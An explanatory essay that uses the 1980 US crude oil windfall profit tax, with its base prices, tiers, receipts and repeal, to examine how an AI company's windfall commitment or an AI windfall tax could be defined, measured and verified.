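# What the 1980 US oil windfall profit tax teaches about defining and measuring an AI windfall trigger

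## What is an AI windfall trigger, and why compare it with a 1980 oil tax?

An AI windfall commitment is an AI company's advance promise to give away part of its gains if they pass a stated level. It responds to the worry that advanced AI could make one company, or a few, richer than any company has ever been, while other people lose their jobs to the same technology. The promise is easy to make while the gains are far off. Deciding later whether it has come due is harder, because the company will have a strong incentive to argue that its profits are smaller than they look or came from something other than AI, and the people waiting for the money will argue the opposite.

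A windfall trigger is the rule that determines when a company's gain becomes a windfall and a payment falls due. Governments that want to tax AI gains need such a rule, and American policymakers are looking at the options. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a windfall profits tax. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of a bill to tax AI companies to finance a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), with aims that include paying dividends and funding housing (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

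The United States had a rule of this kind for oil, the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax (the "oil windfall tax"). It took effect in 1980, and Congress repealed it in 1988.

### The basic terms

A windfall is a gain far larger than anyone expected, or than was needed to prompt the activity that earned it. The word goes back to medieval England, where commoners could not fell trees but could keep branches that the wind blew down, according to *The Return of Windfall Taxation* (2023), by the tax scholars Diniz Magalhães and De Lillo. The paper also gives an example from oil. A company that risks drilling and strikes a new field may make a great deal of money, but it did something to earn it. If a shortage then makes the price of oil jump, the extra money on each barrel is a bonus the company did nothing to earn. The paper concedes that outside clear cases like this one, the line between acceptable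 and excessive profit can look somewhat arbitrary, and that drawing it takes political compromise.

The normal return is the minimum profit investors will accept for an investment, given its risk. If they can get 8% a year from other ventures that look about as risky, they will not fund a $10 billion data centre unless they expect it to earn about $800 million a year. Molly Sherlock and Jane Gravelle, who advise the US Congress on tax, explain in the Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Windfall Profits Taxes* (2022) that, in theory, a tax on profit above the normal return does not change a company's decisions about investing and producing. A tax that takes part of the normal return can reduce investment over the long term.

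The baseline is the level of price, profit or value above which a gain counts as a windfall. A law that taxes the part of a company's annual profit above $50 billion has a baseline of $50 billion.

Governments can tax a windfall with an excise tax or an excess profits tax. An excise tax falls on the sale or production of a good, and the seller owes it even without a profit. An excess profits tax falls on the part of a company's profit above a set baseline. Members of Congress proposed both in 2022, when oil prices were climbing. Under the Big Oil Windfall Profits Tax Act, large producers and importers would have owed half the gap between the current price of Brent crude, a benchmark grade of oil, and its average price from 2015 to 2019. If the average were $60 and the current price $120, a company would owe $30 a barrel, even on a barrel that cost $125 to produce. Under the Stop Gas Price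 Gouging Tax and Rebate Act, large integrated oil companies would have owed half of any profit (strictly, adjusted taxable income) above 110% of what they had earned in the same base period. A company with a base of $10 billion that made $15 billion in 2022 would owe $2 billion, half of the $4 billion above $11 billion. A company that made a loss would owe nothing.

Despite its name, the 1980 oil windfall profit tax was an excise. Producers paid a percentage of the difference between the price of a barrel and a base price that rose with inflation. Excises on AI are also under discussion. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal to tax tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write.

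### Where the idea of an AI windfall commitment came from

*Windfall clause*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it briefly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his version, a company would distribute its profits to shareholders as usual up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and anything above that would go to all of humanity. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, since few companies could expect to reach the ceiling. He added that the vague promise would eventually need to be turned into specific requirements that others could verify.

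*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI companies bind themselves by contract to donate a rising share of their profits once those profits became enormous relative to gross world product, the world economy's total output in a year. It sketched a formula for the amount owed, the Windfall Function, with a handful of brackets like those of an income tax. It roughly defined a windfall as annual profits of 1% of gross world product. In 2018 that would have been about $858 billion, nearly eight times the profit of Saudi Aramco, the most profitable company that year. Cullen O'Keefe explained in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause* that they chose this unusual measure because what matters is how large the profits are relative to the global economy.

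An AI company that makes a fortune from a model it spent years and billions building looks more like a driller who struck oil than one whose existing oil rose in price. If a windfall strictly means a gain from luck, the company might owe nothing. A shorter 2019 paper also titled *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues) defined the windfall by its cause, as profits that a company could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". The 2020 Windfall Function uses only the size of the profits. Size is far easier to check, but it doesn't show whether the company was lucky or whether the profits came from AI.

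Other researchers have since applied the idea to a problem its inventors did not stress. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In the model, a winner-take-all prize gives each rival reason to deploy early and skimp on safety, and splitting the prize equally removes the reason to rush. The paper offers a windfall clause as one way to split it. The clause fits this purpose only loosely, because O'Keefe and his colleagues would send the money to charitable and public purposes, not to the company that came second. But the argument makes the trigger more important, because a rival who doubts that the payment will ever fall due has no reason to slow down.

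### Five choices in any trigger

Whoever writes a trigger has to decide what to measure, what baseline to use, what rates to apply, which costs to deduct, and who checks the figures. Any one of these decisions can reduce a large payment to zero.

A windfall trigger could be based on a price, as in the first of the 2022 oil bills, or on a company's profit, revenue or value. O'Keefe and colleagues chose annual profit but thought market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares, "especially promising". Managers cannot easily lower it without upsetting shareholders. But under this measure, a company could owe money in a year when it made no profit.

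The baseline can be a fixed sum (such as Bostrom's trillion dollars), the company's own past profit, or a share of something that grows. A fixed sum doesn't adjust for economic growth. A trillion dollars of profit would be astonishing today but might be unremarkable if advanced AI had made the economy ten times larger, so O'Keefe and his colleagues tied their baseline to gross world product. A baseline of past profit works poorly for a young company that has lost money for years, because it has hardly any past profit to measure against.

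Rates determine how much of the gain above the baseline the company gives up, and they also affect how it behaves near the line. Suppose a company owed nothing on profits up to a trillion dollars, and a tenth of its entire profit as soon as it passed that mark. One more dollar of profit would cost it $100 billion, so it would arrange its accounts to stay below the mark. The usual solution is to apply each rate only to the slice of profit above a threshold, so that the total owed rises gradually. But then there may be no single moment when the trigger goes off. For ease of discussion, O'Keefe and his colleagues call a clause of this sort triggered once the company owes more than ten cents on an extra dollar of profit.

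People disagree about which costs to subtract from revenue when calculating profit. Suppose an AI company has revenue of $200 billion. It spends $80 billion on running its models and paying its staff, and another $100 billion on research that should pay off over the next five years. If it subtracts all of these costs at once, its profit is $20 billion. If it spreads the research cost over the five years, at $20 billion a year, its profit is $100 billion. With a baseline of $50 billion, the company owes nothing in the first case and a share of $50 billion in the second. Some drafters have tried to rule out particular deductions. Another of the 2022 oil bills, the Stop Profiting Off Putin's War Act, would have made companies add bonuses and share buybacks to the income it taxed. O'Keefe and his colleagues define profit as income before income taxes, and note that the accounting needs more work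 so that the clause doesn't punish prudent reinvestment.

Someone also has to check whether a payment is due. A tax authority can audit a company's books and take it to court, but a voluntary commitment depends on the other party to the contract. In the Windfall Clause, that party is the "distributors", the bodies that would receive the money and pass it on. They would use the company's financial statements and estimates of gross world product from a body such as the World Bank. O'Keefe and his colleagues admit that a company with payments due would be one of the most powerful actors in the world. One safeguard they suggest is to give the distributors access to any AI that could help the company in litigation.

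### Why the oil tax is a useful comparison

In 1980 Congress made all five of these choices in a statute for a whole industry, and the law was in effect for eight years. No AI windfall commitment can offer as much evidence. Every definition affected how much tax oil producers owed, and the record covers what happened when the price of oil moved in ways Congress had not planned for.

Somewhat surprisingly, O'Keefe and colleagues never mention the oil windfall tax, even in their reply to the objection that governments should simply tax windfall profits. Their precedents from public policy are sovereign wealth funds, mainly Norway's oil fund, and the contracts that American cities sometimes sign when they subsidise a sports arena, which compensate the public if the owners sell the team at a windfall price. Neither precedent helps much with measurement. A sovereign wealth fund manages money that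 has already come in, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that such funds do not work by a threshold. The arena contract does have a trigger, but it depends on a single sale and a price set in advance, so nobody has to work out each year how much of a company's income is a windfall.

The oil tax's lessons about measurement should mostly carry over to an AI windfall commitment, even though a tax is compulsory and the commitment is voluntary. O'Keefe and his colleagues describe the payments under their clause as growing until they are "equivalent to a second layer of taxation", and a company that wants to owe less under a contract will look at the same definitions as one that wants to owe less under a tax. The difference matters much more for enforcement, since a company can try to renegotiate a promise in ways that it cannot renegotiate a tax.

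The comparison is weakest in two places, because AI has neither a consistent product to price nor a long-standing price from before the boom. Oil had a known price per barrel, which the government had controlled since 1971 and kept below the world price. When the controls came off, everybody could see roughly how far the price would rise, and legislators could subtract the old price from the new one. Companies post prices for AI tokens, but a token from this year's best model is not the same good as a token from last year's.

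Oil income was also easier to trace, because each barrel came from a particular well that an inspector could visit. An AI company's profit comes from research, data, know-how and trained models, and is often mixed with income from advertising or cloud computing. If a search company earns more after adding a language model to its results page, its accounts will not show how much of the increase came from the model. The Windfall Function avoids this problem by counting all of the company's profit, whatever its source. That is simple, but a company could end up paying out of profits that had nothing to do with AI.

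## How did the 1980 tax define and measure a windfall on a barrel of oil?

Congress measured the windfall on a barrel of oil by subtracting a base price from the price the barrel sold for. For most American oil, the base price was roughly what the government had allowed producers to charge in May 1979, adjusted for inflation. Congress could measure the windfall this way only because the government had controlled domestic oil prices for most of the 1970s.

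### Price controls and the bargain to end them

President Richard Nixon froze wages and prices across the economy in August 1971, when American oil sold for a little over $3 a barrel. The general freeze ended in 1973, but the controls on oil stayed, and Congress extended them that November, at the start of the Arab oil embargo. The government sorted domestic oil into "old" and "new" and at first capped only the price of old oil, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* (2006). In 1975 Congress capped the price of new oil as well. Old oil could then sell for $5.25 a barrel and new oil for $11.28, while imported oil cost about $13.25.

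Oil was classified as "old" or "new" based on the producer's past output, even if the oil itself was identical. The Washington lawyer John Logan explains in *Crude Oil "Windfall Profit" Tax Act of 1980* (1980) that a producer had to calculate a base level of output for each property from its 1972 production. Barrels up to that level were old and barrels above it were new, so one field could yield both on the same day.

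In May 1979 old oil averaged $5.91 a barrel and newer oil $13.02, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act of 1979* (1979). Each made up about a third of domestic production. The rest, mainly from Alaska's North Slope and from stripper wells, which yield no more than about ten barrels a day, sold for around $18.50 delivered to the refinery. Then the revolution in Iran pushed up world prices, and by October oil free of price controls was approaching $30.

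The controls were due to expire in September 1981, but the law let the president begin lifting them in June 1979. President Jimmy Carter announced in his *Energy Address to the Nation* (1979), broadcast that April, that he would do so, removing them gradually over 28 months. He argued that the controls held down American production and encouraged waste. But lifting them would also raise prices on oil that companies had already found, and he warned that without a new tax the companies would "reap huge and undeserved windfall profits". Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that decontrol would bring the industry about $1 trillion in extra revenue between 1980 and 1990, and more than $400 billion in extra profit.

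Carter could lift the controls without a vote, but only Congress could pass the tax. The Congressional Research Service notes that most of Congress had little enthusiasm for decontrol, and that many people doubted it would have gone along without the tax. That December, in his *Windfall Profits Tax Legislation Statement by the President* (1979), Carter called the tax "an essential companion to decontrol" and said he would postpone further price increases for marginal wells (deep wells with low output) until he had a satisfactory tax on his desk. When a challenge to the tax reached the Supreme Court in 1983, the lawyer defending it called it "a quid pro quo for decontrol".

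Carter signed the tax into law in April 1980, and it applied to oil removed on or after 1 March. Logan saw the tax as a continuation of price controls in many respects. Under the controls, buyers of oil had kept the difference between the ceiling and the market price. Under the tax, producers would collect the market price and pay part of the difference to the Treasury.

### The formula

The law reduces to two lines:

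**Windfall = removal price − adjusted base price − state severance tax adjustment**

**Tax = tax rate × windfall**

The removal price was normally the price at which the producer sold the barrel. For companies that refined their own oil, and so had no sale price, the law used a price constructed under existing income tax rules. A price constructed the same way was also the minimum removal price when a company sold oil to a related company, which might otherwise have paid very little for it.

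The base price was harder to settle. The House and the Senate had each passed a bill with separate baselines for the two kinds of controlled oil, about $5.91 for old oil and about $13 for newer oil. The negotiators who reconciled the bills put both kinds into one tier and set each property's base price at the May 1979 ceiling for newer oil, less 21 cents, which averaged about $12.81. In their report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act of 1980* (1980), they estimated that the merger removed about half the complexity of the earlier versions.

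The final law's higher baseline also benefited the owners of old oil. On a barrel of old oil sold for $30, ignoring inflation and state taxes, the House bill would have taken 60% of the $24.09 above the old ceiling of $5.91, or $14.45. The Senate bill would have taken 75%, or $18.07. The final law used a baseline of $12.81, so a major oil company owed 70% of $17.19, or $12.03. The first $6.90 of the price rise no longer counted as a windfall, although the producer had done no more to earn it than to earn the rest. Both bills would have moved old oil to the higher baseline by mid-1984 anyway, so the difference would have shrunk each year.

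The government had already freed the remaining oil from price controls, so there was no ceiling price to use as a base. Congress instead set a national average base price of $15.20 for one group and $16.55 for the other, and told the Treasury to adjust these for each field's quality and location. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) determined that uncontrolled oil had sold for an average of $35.80 in December 1979. Since $15.20 is about 42.5% of $35.80, a producer in the $15.20 group multiplied the price its own oil had sold for that month by 0.42458. Oil that had sold for $40 got a base price of $16.98, and oil that had sold for $30 got $12.74. If a property had sold no uncontrolled oil that month, the producer used the price of oil from the same reservoir or, failing that, from the nearest reservoir with similar oil.

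Using December 1979 prices made the base price hard to manipulate, because the month was over before the law passed. But an interim rule relied on posted prices, the offers that buyers publish for oil in a given field, and a buyer could have retroactively raised its December posting to give its suppliers a higher base price. The negotiators therefore ignored any price posted after 14 January 1980. They also set a minimum base price for fields, chiefly in California, where the December price had been unusually low.

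The formula counted every dollar above these constructed base prices as a windfall, whatever had produced it, which stretched the meaning of the word. Stripper wells had been free of controls since 1976, so their owners gained nothing from Carter's decision, but they did gain from the jump in world prices, which they had done nothing to cause. The case for taxing undiscovered oil was weaker, since whoever drilled for it would be responding to the new price. The Senate Finance Committee concluded that undiscovered oil could not yield a windfall and exempted newly discovered oil from its version of the tax, but the final law taxed it at a lower rate.

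### Adjusting for inflation and state taxes

A base price fixed in dollars would have shrunk in real terms each year, and the tax would have reached further and further into ordinary revenue. Congress tied it to the deflator for gross national product, a measure of prices across the whole economy. The calculation was:

**Adjusted base price = base price × (deflator two quarters before the sale ÷ deflator for April to June 1979)**

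The two-quarter lag gave the government time to publish the figures. For a barrel sold in the spring of 1980, the adjustment covered inflation between the second and fourth quarters of 1979. If prices had risen 5% over that period, a base price of $12.81 would have become $13.45. For oil in the $16.55 group, the law also multiplied the deflator by 1.005 for each quarter, so the base price grew about 2% a year faster than inflation.

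The adjusted base price also depended on the date from which inflation was counted. For stripper oil, the House had chosen a base price of $16 and the Senate committee $15.30, but the Senate version began counting inflation two quarters earlier. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Summary of H.R. 3919* (1979) explains that the two versions therefore led to the same adjusted base price. The final law set the base price at $15.20 and kept the House's later starting date.

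The last part of the formula dealt with severance taxes, which states charge when a company extracts oil. Many are a percentage of the price, so the state collects more per barrel when oil prices rise. Congress let producers subtract the part of the state tax that was due to the windfall. Suppose a state charges 10%. It collects $3.00 on a $30 barrel, but would have collected $1.28 at the base price of $12.81. The producer subtracts the $1.72 difference, which reduces the windfall from $17.19 to $15.47. States might have been tempted to raise their severance taxes at the federal government's expense, and Congress allowed no adjustment for any part of a state's rate above 15%.

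### Why Congress taxed barrels instead of profits

Because the tax was an excise, its basic formula did not depend on profit. Suppose two major companies each sold a barrel from the main group for $30, and one had spent $5 to produce it and the other $10. Each would have owed $12.03, though one had made $25 before the tax and the other $20. The Congressional Research Service points out that the base prices were not even approximately related to what the oil cost to produce. Costs affected the tax only through the net income limitation, which capped the taxable windfall at 90% of the net income from a barrel and so mattered mainly for oil that was expensive to produce.

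Congress could have put a special tax on the increase in each company's total net income. In a later court brief, the Justice Department suggested that Carter and Congress had taxed each barrel instead to simplify enforcement. The first company to buy the oil could calculate the tax from the barrel's sale price, base price and category, and withhold it from its payment to the producer. Nobody had to work out how much of an oil company's profit came from drilling and how much from its refineries or petrol stations.

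But the arithmetic was simple only because the records existed. In *Revenue Effects of the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act* (1983), James Nason of the Congressional Budget Office considered whether Congress could impose a similar tax on natural gas. He wrote that the oil tax required detailed information on every oil-producing property in the country, including how much it produced and in which category. Nobody had systematically collected the equivalent data for gas wells, so he thought a complex windfall tax on gas might be impracticable and Congress might have to settle for a simple excise on all gas. The oil and gas industries overlapped heavily and the government regulated both, so the contrast shows how much a trigger can depend on records that someone began keeping years earlier for another purpose.

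### The tiers

The law divided taxable oil into three tiers. Congress set lower rates where it thought a tax would discourage production more, and it gave a further discount to independent producers (companies without a substantial refining or retail business). The base prices below are 1980 averages before inflation adjustment, and the rates are the original ones.

| Category | What it covered | Base price | Rate for major companies | Rate for independents, first 1,000 barrels a day |
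|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Most oil from reservoirs already producing before 1979 | $12.81 | 70% | 50% |
| Tier 2 | Oil from stripper wells and from the National Petroleum Reserve | $15.20 | 60% | 30% |
| Tier 3 | Newly discovered oil, heavy oil and incremental tertiary oil | $16.55 | 30% | 30% |
| Exempt | Oil owned by state and local governments, by qualifying educational and medical charities, and by Native American tribes and individuals; new oil from much of Alaska; some "front-end" oil sold to finance advanced recovery projects | None | None | None |

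The lower rates applied only to an independent's first 1,000 barrels a day, and the full rate applied to the rest. An independent that produced 1,500 barrels of tier 1 oil a day and sold it at $30 a barrel would have owed about $8,595 on the first 1,000 barrels and $6,017 on the other 500. A major with the same output would have owed about $18,050. Related companies had to share one allowance, and people who only collected royalties on a well did not get the lower rates.

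Most of the categories, like the old price controls, depended on a well's history. Heavy oil was an exception, since producers could identify it by its density. Newly discovered oil generally came from a property that had produced no oil in 1978.

The tax needed a more elaborate rule for incremental tertiary oil, the extra oil that producers get by injecting steam, carbon dioxide or chemicals into a declining field. Congress wanted the lower rate to apply only to this extra oil, so it had to define how much the field would have produced without the injections. It used a fixed formula rather than a separate estimate for each field. The formula took the field's average monthly output between October 1978 and March 1979 and subtracted 1% of that average for each month up to the start of the project, and 2.5% for each month afterwards.

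Suppose a field had averaged 10,000 barrels a month and injections began in December 1980. By January 1982 the assumed output would have fallen by 54%, to 4,600 barrels. If the field actually produced 9,000 barrels that month, 4,400 of them counted as incremental and moved to tier 3, while the other 4,600 stayed in their usual tier. A field that would have declined more slowly than assumed got the lower rate on some oil it would have produced anyway. But the producer and the IRS didn't have to argue about how much the field would have produced without injections, although an engineer still had to certify that the project was genuine.

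Congress exempted most Alaskan oil outside the Sadlerochit reservoir at Prudhoe Bay because it worried that the tax would discourage drilling in extreme climates. It placed Sadlerochit oil in tier 1. The exemption was challenged under the Constitution's requirement that federal excise taxes be uniform throughout the United States, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983).

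Congress kept adjusting the tiers. In 1981 it exempted stripper oil produced by independents, starting in 1983, and began cutting the rate on newly discovered oil. That rate was supposed to reach 15% in 1986, but in 1984 Congress froze it at 22.5%. By 1985 about a third of domestic oil was exempt.

### One barrel in 1980 and one in 1988

If a barrel of tier 1 oil sold for $30 in 1980, with no severance tax and before any inflation adjustment, subtracting the base price of $12.81 left a windfall of $17.19. A major company paid 70% of that, or $12.03, and kept $17.97 to cover its costs and profit. An independent within its daily allowance paid 50%, or $8.60. For newly discovered oil, the base price would have been $16.55, the windfall $13.45, and the tax, at the original 30% rate, about $4.04.

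Actual barrels in 1980 varied a great deal more. Carol Belal and Phil Clark, who worked on the tax's statistics at the IRS, published the totals from the first year's returns in *Windfall Profit Tax Liability for 1980*. Dividing those totals by the number of barrels gives an average for each type of oil:

| 1980 average per barrel | Tier 1 oil taxed at 70% | Newly discovered oil |
|---|---|---|
| Removal price | $23.90 | $36.46 |
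| Adjusted base price | $13.64 | $18.45 |
| Severance tax adjustment | $0.36 | $0.91 |
| Windfall | $9.91 | $17.10 |
| Tax | $6.94 | $5.14 |

The figures come from returns that showed the full calculation. Those returns accounted for only 18% of the tax, so they may not be typical of the largest producers, but they do show how the law's definition worked. Tier 1 oil sold for less than $24 a barrel on average, at least partly because some of it was still under price controls. Logan reports that old oil under controls still averaged about $6.55 a barrel in July 1980. A barrel sold at that price was below its base price, so there was no windfall to tax until the barrel was released from controls. President Ronald Reagan ended the remaining controls in January 1981.

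Newly discovered oil had the larger measured windfall, $17.10 against $9.91, even though the Senate Finance Committee had said it could produce no windfall. Its owners paid less tax per barrel only because Congress had given it a lower rate.

By 1988 the same formula yielded no tax. Oil sold for an average of $13.25 on the world market that year, while inflation had raised the average tier 1 base price to $19.54 by the second quarter. A barrel sold at $13.25 was $6.29 below the base price, and its producer got no refund for the shortfall.

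The fall in the oil price caused most, but not all, of the drop in the tax. At $13.25, the barrel still sold for 44 cents more than the original base price of $12.81. A major company would have owed 31 cents in tax on it if Congress had not adjusted the base price for inflation.

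## What did the tax raise, and why was it repealed?

The oil windfall tax brought in about $80 billion before Congress repealed it in 1988. Forecasters had expected $393 billion by 1990. The government's net gain was about $38 billion, because producers could deduct the windfall tax from their taxable income and so paid less income tax.

### Forecast and receipts

The table compares the 1980 forecast, which Nason reproduces, with the tax the IRS recorded from producers' returns and the money that reached the Treasury. The tax figures come from Francis's 1999 IRS article, *Federal Excise Taxes, Including the Slow Death of Expired Taxes*, and the Treasury figures come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the federal fiscal year runs from October to September.

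| Fiscal year | Forecast in 1980 | Recorded by the IRS | Received by the Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 1981 | 21.0 | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| 1982 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 18.4 |
| 1983 | 35.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 |
| 1984 | 37.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| 1985 | 39.5 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 1986 | 40.9 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| 1987 | 42.5 | 0.01 | 0 |

By the Treasury's count, the tax raised $30.2 billion in its first two fiscal years, more than the forecast of $26.1 billion. This was perhaps partly because President Reagan ended price controls eight months early, which let more barrels sell above their base price. Forecasters also raised their oil price forecasts in 1981, according to *Windfall Profit Tax on Crude Oil* (Lazzari, 1990), a report for Congress. Receipts then fell every year.

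The IRS column shows $8.9 billion for fiscal 1986, more than in either of the two years before. The Congressional Research Service reprints that figure, yet also states that producers owed no tax in 1986. Part of the discrepancy arises because fiscal 1986 began in October 1985, when much oil still sold above its base price. Chung's *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, 1985* reports $1.0 billion of tax on oil sold from October to December 1985, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Taxes on production and imports* records $0.4 billion for calendar 1986. Together, these come to about $1.4 billion of new tax for the whole fiscal year.

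Most of the rest was probably tax on oil sold in earlier years. Chung explains that the IRS counts collections when it records a return, so one total can cover several periods. The running totals fit that explanation. By the end of fiscal 1985 the IRS had recorded $5.1 billion less than the Treasury had received, and a year later the two totals were within $1.5 billion of each other. The Treasury's $2.3 billion is therefore the better figure for 1986. Lazzari (1987) used it in a report written during the repeal debate in Congress.

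The forecast for 1987 also appears as two different figures. The Congressional Research Service gives $52.5 billion, but its total of $393 billion adds up only with the $42.5 billion in the original forecast.

### Why half the money was not a gain

Producers deducted the windfall tax from their taxable income as a business expense. A major company that paid $12.03 in windfall tax on a barrel of tier 1 oil therefore owed $5.53 less in corporate income tax, at the 46% rate, and the government collected a net $6.50.

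The Congressional Research Service applied the corporate tax rate to each year's total and estimated that the government lost $36.7 billion in income tax this way. It also subtracted $5.5 billion of tax on oil from federal land, because buyers withheld the tax and paid the government that much less for its oil. That left a net gain of $37.8 billion, 17% of the $223 billion that forecasters had expected.

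The summary of the same report gives the expected net gain as $175 billion, which is probably a mix-up. In 1990, Lazzari used that figure for the extra income tax that officials expected from higher oil prices even without a windfall tax. That extra income tax was more than three-quarters of what the windfall tax was expected to add.

The same arithmetic would apply to a deductible AI windfall tax or voluntary payment. The larger the deduction, the more of the payment the company would recover through lower ordinary taxes.

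### How the gap closed

Francis reports that the forecast assumed oil would sell for $30 a barrel at the end of 1979 and that the price would then rise 2% a year faster than inflation. The tier 1 base price rose only with inflation, so under this forecast the windfall on a tier 1 barrel would have grown from $17.19 to about $23.76 in ten years, in 1979 dollars.

Instead, new oil fields and energy conservation pushed the price down while inflation pushed the base price up. The average American barrel sold for $33.09 in the spring of 1981 and $25.43 at the end of 1985, a fall of 23%. Over the same period, the total windfall that producers reported fell 87%, from $11.9 billion a quarter to $1.6 billion, according to Chung. Exemptions and falling output explain some of that, but most of it happened because the windfall was only the part of the price above the base price. If a barrel sells for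 $30 and its base price is $20, a 10% fall in the price removes 30% of the windfall.

Some oil dropped out of the tax well before prices collapsed. In the first quarter of 1985, producers paid tax at the 70% rate on 88.5 million barrels from the Sadlerochit reservoir in Alaska. In the second quarter they paid it on only 2.7 million, mainly because the price had fallen below the base price (Chung, *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, Third Quarter 1985*). Newly discovered oil, which had produced large windfalls in 1980, sold for an average of $25.40 at the end of 1985, below its base price of $26.69. Producers reported 106 million barrels of it that quarter and owed about $4 million in tax on it.

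Crude oil then fell from about $30 a barrel in the autumn of 1985 to just over $10 the next summer, far below every tier's average base price.

Congress had also narrowed the tax. Georgia Tech (2026), an economist's article on new windfall tax bills, lists the growing exemptions among the reasons for the shortfall, but they explain only a small part of it. Nason estimated that the changes made by 1982 reduced receipts by about $1.2 billion in fiscal 1983, when he expected receipts to fall $21 billion short of the original forecast. Lazzari's adjustments for the laws of 1981, 1982 and 1984 lowered the forecast by about $23 billion through 1989. The total shortfall by then was about $264 billion.

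### A projection is not a receipt

Congress relied on the forecast in the same act that created the tax. Francis reports that the tax was meant to raise $227.7 billion net, or $212.2 billion after energy conservation incentives and other tax cuts, and that the act also set up programmes to help low-income families with energy costs. If the tax cuts cost the expected $15.5 billion, they offset about two-fifths of the revenue the windfall tax actually added.

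By May 1983 oil prices had fallen short of expectations, and Nason cut the revenue forecast for fiscal 1986 from $40.9 billion to $10.3 billion and the forecast for fiscal 1987 from $42.5 billion to $9.6 billion. Even the lower forecasts were far too high, as the Treasury received $2.3 billion in 1986 and nothing in 1987.

Anyone who budgets on an AI windfall trigger would face the same problem, because a small error in forecasting profit becomes a large error in forecasting the payment. Suppose a company owes half of its profit above $80 billion, and forecasters expect it to earn $100 billion and pay $10 billion. If it earns $90 billion, the payment falls to $5 billion, and if it earns $80 billion, there is no payment. A profit of $120 billion would double the payment. The early oil receipts show that a strong first year doesn't make later forecasts reliable.

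Oil taxes are still prone to these swings. Georgia Tech describes a 2026 bill that would take half the gap between the current price of Brent crude and its 2025 average of $69. At July's average price of $84, producers would owe $7.50 a barrel, but if the price fell 18%, they would owe nothing. In Britain, receipts from a windfall tax on North Sea oil and gas are on course to double from their 2024–25 level.

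An AI fund would be safest spending only money it has already received, or the returns on that money. This matters for proposals like Senator Sanders's, which would use a tax on AI companies to help pay for dividends and housing. Households would come to depend on both, and their rent and demand for dividends would not fall in a year when AI profits did.

### How much oil went unproduced

Domestic producers could not pass the tax on to refiners, who would have bought untaxed imported oil instead. Producers therefore kept less of the price of each barrel, and some barrels were no longer worth pumping.

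The Congressional Research Service estimated the lost output by multiplying the percentage fall in the price producers kept by the price elasticity of supply, a number for how strongly output responds to price. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in price cuts output by 5%. If the tax took $3 from a $30 barrel, then, output would fall by 2% at an elasticity of 0.2 and by 8% at an elasticity of 0.8. The service ran the calculation for three elasticities and added up the years 1980 to 1986:

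| Assumed elasticity | Lost output (million barrels) | Share of US production | Share of US imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 320 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 795 | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.8 | 1,269 | 4.8% | 12.7% |

The report's summary gives the upper estimate as 8.0% of production. That looks like an error, since the upper estimate of 1,269 million barrels was 4.8% of production, and 8.0% is the middle estimate as a share of imports.

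These numbers are estimates, because nobody can observe how much oil producers would have pumped without the tax. They vary fourfold because the assumed elasticities do. The service took its range of elasticities from a survey of 20 studies. Those from the 1970s and early 1980s put the elasticity anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, later ones tended to find smaller values, and a few found negative ones, which would mean that producers pump less when the price goes up. Lazzari had done the same calculation in 1990 with elasticities of 0.5 and 1.0 and concluded that the tax had cut production by 3% to 6%.

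In *Taxes and U.S. Oil Production*, the economist Nirupama Rao later estimated how producers responded to the tax, using monthly output from more than 140,000 onshore wells in California over 31 years. The tax's tiers made the study possible because two wells pumping similar oil in the same month could face very different rates. Rao could therefore separate the effect of the tax from other changes in the oil market, including changes in producers' price expectations. Most of the response came from wells that kept pumping at a slower rate, and Rao found no significant evidence that producers moved output from highly taxed wells to lightly taxed ones.

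The published version, Rao (2018), put the elasticity between 0.295 and 0.371. With that range, the Congressional Research Service's calculation would give a loss of roughly 470 to 590 million barrels, or about 2% of production. This estimate is better than one based on assumed elasticities, but it is still rough, because Rao studied a single state and measured the response of existing wells, not the exploration that the tax may have discouraged. The tax was also temporary, which gave producers a reason to leave oil in the ground until it expired, so Rao treats the result as an upper limit on how they would respond to a permanent tax.

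All of these losses are relative to free prices with no windfall tax, a combination Congress might never have accepted. The Congressional Research Service concluded that ending the price controls and adding the tax left the country less dependent on imports than keeping the controls would have.

### A tax with an expiry date

Congress designed the tax to be temporary. The phase-out would begin once the tax had raised $227.3 billion net, but no earlier than January 1988 and no later than January 1991. Each producer's bill would then shrink by 3 percentage points a month until it reached zero after 33 months.

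The tax was to end once it had raised about as much as forecasters expected it to raise by the end of 1990. The calendar-year projections that Nason reproduces add up to $227.7 billion net from 1980 to 1990, which is very close to the revenue target. The tax could therefore expire early if oil boomed, but in a slump it would run for its full term and collect little. By 1987 it had raised about $43 billion net, and Lazzari thought it nearly impossible for it to raise the rest. Without repeal, it would have lasted until the autumn of 1993.

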